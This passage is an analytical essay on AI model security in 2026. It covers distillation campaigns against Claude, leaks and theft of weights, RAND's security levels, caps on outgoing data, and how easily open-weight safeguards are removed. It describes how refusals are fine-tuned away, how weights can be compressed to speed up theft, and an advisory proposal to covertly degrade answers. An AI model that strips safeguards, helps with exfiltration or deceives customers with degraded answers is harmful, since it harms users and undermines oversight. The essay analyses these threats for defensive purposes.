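Lambert calculated that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges would total between 150 and 400 billion tokens if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Epoch put MiniMax's share at perhaps 100 billion, which is still 25 times as much text as the R1 distillation needed. But Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to make a noticeable difference to its next model.

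In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. On September 10, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies of distillation. The counts in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) and unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) add up to about 190 million exchanges, presumably the basis for reports of "nearly 200 million".

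Two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named six companies, five of which were also on Anthropic's list.

| Company | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, September | Named in the US advisory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million (May to July) | Yes |
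| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May to July) | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) | Yes |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | Yes |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | No |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Yes |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | No |
| StepFun | Not named | Not named | Yes |

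These numbers don't show how fast distillation grew, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. The June and September figures for Alibaba also overlap, and an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Infobae reports that Alibaba also used Claude to build its training infrastructure and do research, which is useful to a competitor but isn't distillation.

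One of the September accusations is that Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 requests from its own users to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that conversations DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed into Claude included sensitive information from multinational companies and "state-affiliated actors". If that is right, some Chinese users who had chosen a Chinese model were unknowingly sending their data to an American company.

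The US advisory makes the strongest claim about what distillation achieved, describing it as the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". It says the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. It also calls DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because the figure leaves out the value of the copied data.

Parts of the advisory are careless. It says DeepSeek used several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but one of them is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, although OpenAI published that model's weights. The agencies say Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5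 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report says only one of its distillation cases involved a model of that class, and Infobae's account links Fable with Zhipu. The agencies and Anthropic could both be right, because Anthropic described only selected cases.

In February, Lambert did not think distillation was crucial to what Chinese laboratories could do. Sokhansanj made a related argument in July, noting that DeepSeek had sent Claude far fewer requests than the other two companies but was still among China's strongest developers. The September count for DeepSeek weakens that argument, although exchanges from July can't explain models it had already released.

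There is fairly good evidence that some of these companies collected Claude's answers on a very large scale, though much of it comes from Anthropic. The evidence that this accounts for their progress is much weaker, because the number of requests doesn't show what a model learned from the answers. A researcher could test this by training two copies of a model, one with Claude's answers and one without, but nobody outside the accused companies has the rest of their training data. Sokhansanj wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to investigate how much distillation contributes and whether it removes safeguards. Anthropic says distilled models are unlikely to keep their safeguards.

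### Replies, and the charge of double standards

Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, and LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks* reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's September accusation.

China's commerce ministry called the US claims groundless and a pretext for "industrial monopoly". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that a ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. The spokesperson promised countermeasures if Washington used it as a reason to suppress Chinese companies. The newspaper added that the advisory offered no evidence. After Anthropic's June accusation, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims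 against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who saw the accusation as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Less than three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

The complaint about evidence has some merit, since outsiders can't check account records that only Anthropic holds. But the ministry's defence of distillation doesn't answer the accusation. Anthropic and the US agencies call distillation legitimate in itself. They object to the false identities and to the use of a service that its owner had closed to these companies.

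The charge of double standards is harder to dismiss. American developers built their models partly from text and code scraped from the internet, mostly without asking the people who wrote it. Sokhansanj adds that they have benefited from open-source software and published research, and use their customers' data to improve their models. He worries that the large developers could be allowed to learn from everyone else while nobody is allowed to learn from them. In July, Beijing also accused American developers of training on Chinese models.

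Opening thousands of accounts under false names is different from reading a public web page, so a developer could reasonably complain about how the companies got access. But that difference doesn't make the answers the developer's property, and Sokhansanj argues that US law mostly doesn't either. Copyright requires a human author, and distillation doesn't copy a model's code. Trade-secret law, which xAI struggled to use against OpenAI, is also a poor fit, because anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. He finds the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, more promising. Breaking a website's terms of service generally doesn't violate it, but using false accounts to get back in after the developer has cut off access might.

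Sokhansanj allowed one exception on trade secrets, for cases where distillers could get a model's full hidden reasoning. In July he saw no evidence that they could. Anthropic's September report alleges that Alibaba and Moonshot extracted Claude's reasoning. No court has tested the claim, but if Anthropic can prove it, a developer might have a better trade-secret case than Sokhansanj expected.

### What defences cost

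A single request from a distiller can look innocent, so developers look for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts about one valuable skill. In February Anthropic said that it had built classifiers to detect such patterns, was sharing its findings with other laboratories and cloud companies, and had tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups. Honest customers lose time and privacy to those checks, and complaints about Anthropic's ID checks suggest that a few may also lose access.

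Hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers less useful for distillation, because the reasoning shows the student model how to reach an answer. Interconnects suggests that fear of distillation is why Google soon stopped showing users the reasoning of its Gemini models. Some early academic research had depended on that reasoning. Hiding it also means that other users lose a way to check how the model reached its conclusion.

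Anthropic reported on October 12, 2026, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, that new measures had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the measures restrict how reasoning data can move between accounts, block attempts to extract it, and penalise persistent abusers with bans, usage limits and charges for blocked queries.

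Anthropic says it has reduced distillation attacks by 90 to 99%, but it calls the evidence early, and nobody has independently confirmed the claim. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is now "10 to 100 times lower" than before. That figure doesn't cover all copying, since distillers can also train on final answers. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that the company measured the fall on its own platform and that distillers may have turned to other providers. Anthropic also can't count extraction it fails to notice, so the true fall could be smaller.

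The difference between a 90% cut and a 99% cut could determine whether a distiller still gets enough data. If a distiller had been collecting 100 billion useful tokens, as MiniMax may have done, a 90% cut would leave 10 billion and a 99% cut would leave 1 billion. The R1 distillation used about 4 billion. The comparison is rough, because R1's students were learning from a weaker teacher and the tokens aren't all of the same kind, but it suggests that the lower end of Anthropic's range might still leave a patient distiller with enough.

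This protection also burdens ordinary customers. Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%. If that rate is measured per request, a business that sends a million harmless requests could have up to a thousand blocked. Since September 24, the company has also charged for some blocked requests, KultureGeek reports, and some customers have had to change their software to fit the new restrictions on reasoning. Anthropic has also lost revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

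The US agencies make a more troubling recommendation, that developers subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation, to make the copied data less useful. A customer who gets a subtly worse answer instead of an error message doesn't know that anything went wrong, and might use the answer in a medical database or a bridge design. Anthropic has already had to drop a policy of this kind after researchers objected.

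A developer can also keep its best model away from the public so that distillers can't collect its answers. Anthropic's strictest safeguards seem to have had a similar effect on Zhipu, which reportedly tried to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities, found the defences too difficult and moved to the older Opus 4.6. Zhipu's move to an older model may not have helped Anthropic much. According to the Tribune, Anthropic claims that Zhipu used abilities extracted from American models to develop GLM-5.3, which a US government centre has assessed as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far.

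Withholding a model also means giving up most of the money it could earn. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will stop selling API access soon, and he thinks it is nearly impossible to prevent distillation completely while laboratories sell that access.

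## Theft and accidental release of models

Distillation gives a competitor an imitation of a model, while someone who copies the weights gets the model itself and can skip training. News reports of stolen or leaked AI usually concern smaller losses, which are most usefully sorted by whether the developer can undo them.

A developer can cancel a stolen password or API key, which ends the intruder's access. Leaked source code is harder to deal with because the developer can't delete other people's copies, but it can change its own program, and the leaked version is of limited use without the model. Competitors won't forget a leaked plan or training method either, but plans become public at launch anyway, and rivals often work out a method within months. If a model's weights leak, the developer can't recall the copy and has no comparable remedy.

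### Access through contractors and testers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5 that it considered too dangerous for general release, and offered it to a limited number of companies for testing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. The Next Web reported that they proved this to Bloomberg with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) attributed the group's access partly to one member's job at an outside contractor.

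Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment or affected its core systems. If that is right, the group could use the model but never had the weights. Anthropic could end the access by closing the route through the contractor, but it couldn't take back any answers the group had already saved. A list of software flaws, for example, would stay useful until somebody fixed them.

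The second case cost a developer money but gave away very little. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, runs models from several companies. In March 2026 one of its researchers put an app for running agents on the public internet, and a bug silently disabled the login. An attacker found the app, took an API key from it and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks, as METR (2026) disclosed on August 31. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily. The developer had also given it the credits for free, with no spending limit on the key. Once METR traced the problem, it revoked the researcher's access and replaced the credentials.

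That key only worked for models that anyone could pay to use. METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to models without their normal safeguards, but this researcher had no access to those. In May, other attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses, making heavy use of AI agents. METR had been warned that they seemed to want money and might be looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a database that included some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never exploited it.

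In both cases the weak point was outside the developer. A developer that wants contractors, business customers and independent testers has to give them access, so it depends partly on their security. It could limit that access, but outside testers would then find fewer of its model's faults.

### Leaked code, plans and methods

On March 30, 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code, its programming agent, with a file that let readers turn the scrambled program back into readable source code. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the leak contained more than 500,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files, covering how the agent is organised and uses tools. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak was not a security breach. The company quickly withdrew the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies of the code, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

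Anthropic kept control of Claude throughout. NDTV reported that the leak did not include model weights or user data. A competitor could study how Anthropic had built the software around its model and see some unreleased features, but would still need a model good enough to make that software useful.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, noted that the company had accidentally revealed the existence of Mythos only days earlier. That leak of plans gave competitors a little advance warning of the model, which Anthropic announced in April, but no information about how to build it.

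A leaked training method could do much more damage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in July 2026 as a companion to its study of weights, examines how developers could protect such methods. A company has to protect code, documents and messages as well as what researchers remember, and a glimpse of a screen may be enough to reveal a method.

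The main recommendation is to divide up the knowledge so that each researcher sees only what their work requires. Against the most capable states, a developer might also need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. These measures would be expensive. Researchers who couldn't discuss their work with colleagues would also probably work more slowly, and some would leave for a laboratory with fewer restrictions.

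### Known losses of weights

The best-known loss of weights is still the 2023 leak of LLaMA, the model behind Sernau's argument that Google had no moat. Meta had been sharing the weights with researchers who applied for them, and somebody posted them online. Nobody had to break into Meta, but the result was much the same as a theft. RAND described LLaMA as irreversibly leaked. With less confidence, it also counted a model from the French company Mistral AI, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

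As of late 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a theft of a closed frontier model's weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Reports that sound like one tend to be about something else. For example, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) covered a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move records of a model's reasoning between models. Moving these records could make distillation cheaper, but it doesn't expose the weights.

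The lack of a public case is only mildly reassuring. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never learned of the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about, and most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone finds them. An intelligence agency that had stolen a model would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret and use the model privately. Hobbyists are more likely to post what they take, as happened with LLaMA, so the public record is probably more complete for hobbyists than for governments.

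### What a thief still needs

A thief first needs hardware to run the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes one terabyte. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 13 of them, and the text being processed takes further memory. This requirement rules out most hobbyists but not a company or government. Serving millions of users would take far more chips.

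The thief also lacks the developer's software for running the model. Free programs can run published models, but if a closed model has an unusual architecture, engineers would have to adapt those programs, perhaps without documentation.

A stolen copy doesn't receive the developer's later improvements. Someone who stole Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have been a version behind by June 9, when Anthropic released Mythos 5. A thief with a lot of compute could keep training the copy, but would then have to pay for some of the work the theft was meant to avoid.

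How much these gaps matter depends on what the thief wants. A company hoping to sell a rival service would need the chips, the software and a steady supply of new versions. A state wanting to find flaws in another country's power stations might need only the old model and a few racks of machines. The state would also avoid the developer's account checks and any filters outside the model.

### RAND's five security levels

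Discussions of how well a developer protects its model weights often start with RAND's 2024 study. After interviewing about 30 experts, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
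| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers making untargeted attempts | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying harder, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
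| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Near-total isolation of stored weights, eight independent layers |

Each of RAND's security levels includes the protections from the levels below it. SL3 is the first level to cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a developer at SL2. A company could therefore follow ordinary industry practice carefully and still have little protection against a disgruntled employee.

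The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels and disagreed sharply about the upper ones. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against any attacker. Others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on no more than a few dozen. That limit is hard to meet when research involves hundreds of people, unless most of them work through interfaces that make the weights hard to copy.

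Because the levels are defined by attackers' abilities, a developer can drop to a lower level without removing any protection. METR's attackers in May 2026 were already using agents to search for vulnerabilities. If AI gives a small criminal group abilities that only a large one had in 2024, measures that once met SL2 may no longer be enough. RAND expected to revise its lists of measures over time, so a developer that completed the 2024 list for a level can't assume it still meets that level.

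### How far developers have got

When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the model's weights. The controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to judge whether the weights were highly protected against theft by non-state attackers.

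This sounds roughly like SL3 on RAND's scale, though it may fall slightly short because Anthropic was still working on defences against more sophisticated insiders. The comparison is loose, since Anthropic used its own standard and assessed itself. Anthropic acknowledged in its accompanying report that its first attempt would almost certainly have faults.

Outsiders have little to check such claims against. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that laboratories' actual security levels are not publicly stated, so she could only estimate them. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. RAND's list for SL2 rules this out, so any laboratory where this happens with a frontier model lacks a fairly basic protection, however well it protects its data centres.

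RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though this doesn't commit their companies to following it. The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

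Thiergart and colleagues wanted to start early because developers would need specially constructed buildings, and chip companies would need years to add protections that current AI chips lack. For example, some of Nvidia's memory protections still rely on the computer that hosts the chip, and the company's designs don't account for an attacker with physical access. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help. In an essay for the think tank IFP, some of the people behind RAND's levels called for a national effort to reach SL5.

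A developer that reached SL5 would have to give up some convenience and possibly some business. The draft puts the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. This isolation suits a model that only the developer's own researchers use, but it is much harder to apply to a model that customers reach over the internet.

### Limiting how fast the weights can leave

Weights are large, and a developer can use that to its advantage by capping the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. For a model with $N$ parameters stored at $b$ bytes each, a cap of $r$ bits a second gives a transfer time of

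$$T=\frac{8Nb}{r}$$

There are eight bits in a byte. A trillion parameters at one byte each therefore make 8 trillion bits, which take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, to leave at 100 megabits a second. At 1 megabit a second they take about 93 days. The result changes in direct proportion to the size of the file:

| Model | File size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second |
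| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days |
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| 100 billion parameters, 1 byte each | 100 gigabytes | 2.2 hours | 9 days |

These times assume that the thief can use the whole allowance without interruption. A real thief would have to share it with customers, because cutting off every customer for 22 hours would prompt an investigation. A thief who took only a tenth of the allowance would need ten times as long. The calculation also assumes a single exit. If a developer keeps copies at 100 sites and the thief can take a different hundredth of the model from each, a theft that would have taken 93 days takes less than one, so the developer has to monitor the total leaving all sites as well as the amount leaving each. A network cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying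 out a disk.

Customer traffic also limits how low a cap on outbound data can go. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a service that sends out about as much data each day as its one-terabyte model contains, an average of 93 megabits a second. A cap of 100 megabits a second would leave almost no room for busy periods. A cap of 1 megabit a second would shut the service down, though a cap that low makes more sense for an internal model or a store of weights that rarely needs to send anything out.

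Rinberg and colleagues therefore developed a system that looks for data hidden in a server's ordinary answers by checking whether the model would have produced them. In tests on open-weight models with up to about 30 billion parameters, they estimated that this could stretch a one-day theft to more than 200 days. A delay that long might be enough, because the developer would have longer to notice the theft and the thief might end up with a model already overtaken by newer ones.

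Compression can make a model faster to steal. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that a thief willing to spend effort restoring a model afterwards could compress it far more than developers normally do. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters lost only 1.6 percentage points on a general-knowledge test after they compressed it to 1.15 bits per parameter. With the same compression, a trillion-parameter model would take about 13 days to transfer at 1 megabit per second, or just over three hours at 100 megabits per second.

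A frontier model might not survive this compression as well. When Brown and colleagues compressed a 7-billion-parameter model slightly less, its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though they also put much less work into restoring it. They think larger models may be easier to compress, but for those models they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the restored models performed. I think the 13-day figure is a reason not to rely on the 93-day one, but I wouldn't use it as a forecast.

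In May 2025, Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and expected to tighten them until a thief would struggle to remove the weights before being noticed. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and that legitimate users would hardly notice them, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt normal use. The SL5 draft takes the idea furthest, with physical limits on the connections around the weights and encrypted disks for any larger transfer. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centres.

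Brown and colleagues also tested a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. After a theft, it might help prove where the model came from and which part of the company's security had failed, but the developer could not use it to recall the copy. The mark survived ordinary further training, but they did not test whether it would survive a thief's attempts to remove it.

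## What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A developer that publishes its weights gives everyone the file that a thief would otherwise have to steal. On July 27, 2026, Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, its most capable model, after offering the model for eleven days only through its own service.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot also released a technical report, some of the low-level code that makes the model run quickly, and tools for running many agents at once (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*).

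### Access, monitoring, updates and withdrawal

Moonshot can still ban a customer from its own service, but the customer can get K3 from another company. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven companies offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The weights alone would fill the memory of 20 Nvidia H100 chips, so most people will use K3 through a hosting company rather than run it themselves. The hosting company can check accounts and filter requests if it chooses, but Moonshot has no control over someone who rents the chips and runs K3 directly.

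Monitoring depends on requests passing through the developer's servers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported the accounts. If the same people had run K3 on their own machines, Moonshot would have had no requests to inspect or to learn from when improving the safeguards on its next model.

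A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but nobody has to install it. People usually install security fixes for ordinary software because the flaw puts them at risk. A flaw in a model's safeguards mostly puts other people at risk, and anyone exploiting it has a good reason to keep the old version. The security company Mindgard told CBS News that it had talked an earlier Kimi model out of its restrictions and then alerted Moonshot. Even an immediate fix would have left every existing download as it was. (Mindgard sells protection against such attacks, and a model that agrees to describe a weapon may still describe it wrongly.)

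A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the power to withdraw it more completely than any other power. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in June because it or its partners controlled every copy that customers used. Moonshot could delete K3 from Hugging Face, which would inconvenience new users, but the downloaded copies would keep working. They run without contacting Moonshot, and their owners can copy them again. Even the technology companies campaigning for open weights acknowledge in their joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control".

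### Why safeguards come off

Developers usually protect a closed model by training it to refuse certain requests and by adding classifiers and account checks around it. Publishing the weights releases the model without those classifiers and checks. The trained refusals remain, but anyone who has the weights can change them.

Refusal training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites earlier research which found that fine-tuning, a short period of further training, typically adds a thin "wrapper" around the model's existing abilities. A model that refuses a dangerous chemistry question still has the knowledge to answer it. Somebody who wants the answer only has to train away the refusal, which takes far less data and compute than teaching a model chemistry.

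In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well refusals survive when a model is altered. They tried nine ways of altering each of 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, searching for the settings that did the most damage. They scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, because a compliant model that has lost its abilities isn't much of a threat.

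Every model rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, resisted no better in a smaller set of tests. Further training made some models more willing to answer harmful requests even when the training material was harmless, so a business that adapts a model for its own purposes can weaken the safeguards by accident.

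These scores measure willingness to help, not whether the help would work. The models were also tiny compared with K3. Altering a model with trillions of parameters takes much more hardware, which might deter hobbyists. But only one person has to do it and post the result. When CBS News searched Hugging Face using a term for models with their refusals removed, it found more than 8,000 models.

### Safeguards meant to survive alteration

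A developer can train a model to resist tampering. In one method, TAR, the developer simulates attacks on the weights during training and adjusts the model to make those attacks less effective. When Hossain and colleagues tested a model protected this way, its worst score for harmful answers was 0.12 lower than the unprotected version's. But its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 without the protection. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though part came from the model failing to give answers in the requested format. Few companies would publish a model that lost so much ability for such a small gain in safety.

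Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models each. Four of the defences barely changed the average result of malicious attacks on the two models that had already had instruction training. Some defences helped against a deliberately weak attack that used few training steps and only 2% harmful data. One cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model but only to 0.41 on another. Such defences might prevent accidental damage or discourage a casual user, but they would not stop a determined one.

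Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that the inventors of these defences commonly reported, in their original papers, resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers could confirm only several hundred. The inventors had usually chosen their own attacks, so they could more easily miss the ones that worked.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some on all of the text and others on a version without documents related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents. In one version of the filter, a small AI classifier then read some of these and restored the harmless ones.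 The strictest version used keywords alone and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology over 10,000 steps. The models still did substantially worse on threat-related questions than the unfiltered model. The best earlier safeguards had failed after less than a tenth as much training. Further training on harmless data quickly undid one of those earlier safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

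This is a real improvement, but the hostile training took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and a state or a well-funded group could use far more computing power. The questions tested knowledge of weapons-related biology, which is only a rough proxy for the ability to make a weapon. The models were also weak by current standards, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped once the unfiltered model could answer about half of a public set of such questions.

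Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding a second safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material prevented this, until attackers combined further training with supplied text. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood that combination. They point out that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model's help, though a model that can explain the paper and combine it with twenty others could still be useful.

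Later evidence supports filtering for some subjects. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites newer studies in which filtering took orders of magnitude more compute to undo than other safeguards. Developers of biological models already filter training data. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. But further training on those genomes can improve some of the abilities the developers wanted to limit.

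Hacking would be much harder to filter out, because finding a security flaw requires many of the same skills as finding an ordinary bug. A developer that removed everything useful to an attacker would probably end up with a poor programming model, and the ability to handle long programming tasks is one of K3's main selling points.

### What a licence can still do

Moonshot keeps some legal control over K3 through its licence. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone use, alter, redistribute and sell the model, with conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to models for others to run or fine-tune must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies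 to a company that uses the model only internally.

Moonshot's K2 licence of July 2025 had the display rule but not the separate agreement. The newsletter Interconnected calls the new revenue threshold "comically low", because nearly every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. So Moonshot can give individuals and start-ups K3 for free while charging the companies most likely to take its customers.

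The licence works best against identifiable companies with money and a reputation to lose. A cloud company can't easily hide that it sells K3, and its business customers would worry about a lawsuit. The licence is less effective against an anonymous user who strips out the safeguards. It requires users to obey the law, but someone planning a cyberattack already intends to break the law. Moonshot would have to learn of the misuse and identify the person before it could sue, and winning wouldn't delete anyone else's copy.

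### How good Kimi K3 is

Moonshot says K3 trails the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but does better on some tasks. Its published results compare K3 with Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and other models. The table shows percentages for a selection of tests, some on which K3 did well and some on which it did badly.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
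| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
| HLE-Full, without tools (expert-level questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| ProgramBench (rebuilding software from scratch) | 77.8 | 76.8 | 77.6 | 71.9 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 |
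| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 |

Across 35 tests, The Decoder counted about seven first places for K3 and more for Fable 5. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Moonshot ran different models with different agent software. Anthropic's safeguards also affected some scores. On one long programming test, Fable 5 triggered a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its result. But the independent testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the models similarly. In July, it gave 60 points to Fable 5 and 57 to K3, which was about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

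K3 was further behind in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it before Moonshot released the weights, and published their results on July 23 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, ExploitBench, a model gets 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser and tries to turn each one into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader, scored 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

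The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. A real company could be considerably harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders watching it and its designers had made sure a route through it existed.

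K3 was clearly less dangerous than its closed competitors in these tests, but UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full abilities. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so an attacker wouldn't need to remove them. Other people can also train K3 further for cybersecurity, so its July score may understate what later versions can do.

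### Why developers publish, and why some stop

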